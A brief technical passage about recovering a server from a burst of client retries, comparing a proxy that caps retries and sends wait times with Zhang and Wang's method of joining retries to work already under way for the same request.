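Service recovered when a proxy rejected retries beyond 10% of first attempts and told clients how long to wait, although many requests from the burst never received an answer. Zhang and Wang got better results by connecting each retry to the work already under way for the same request. The server then answered every request from the burst onward, though some answers came late. This method failed if the server cancelled abandoned work immediately, before the retry could connect to it.
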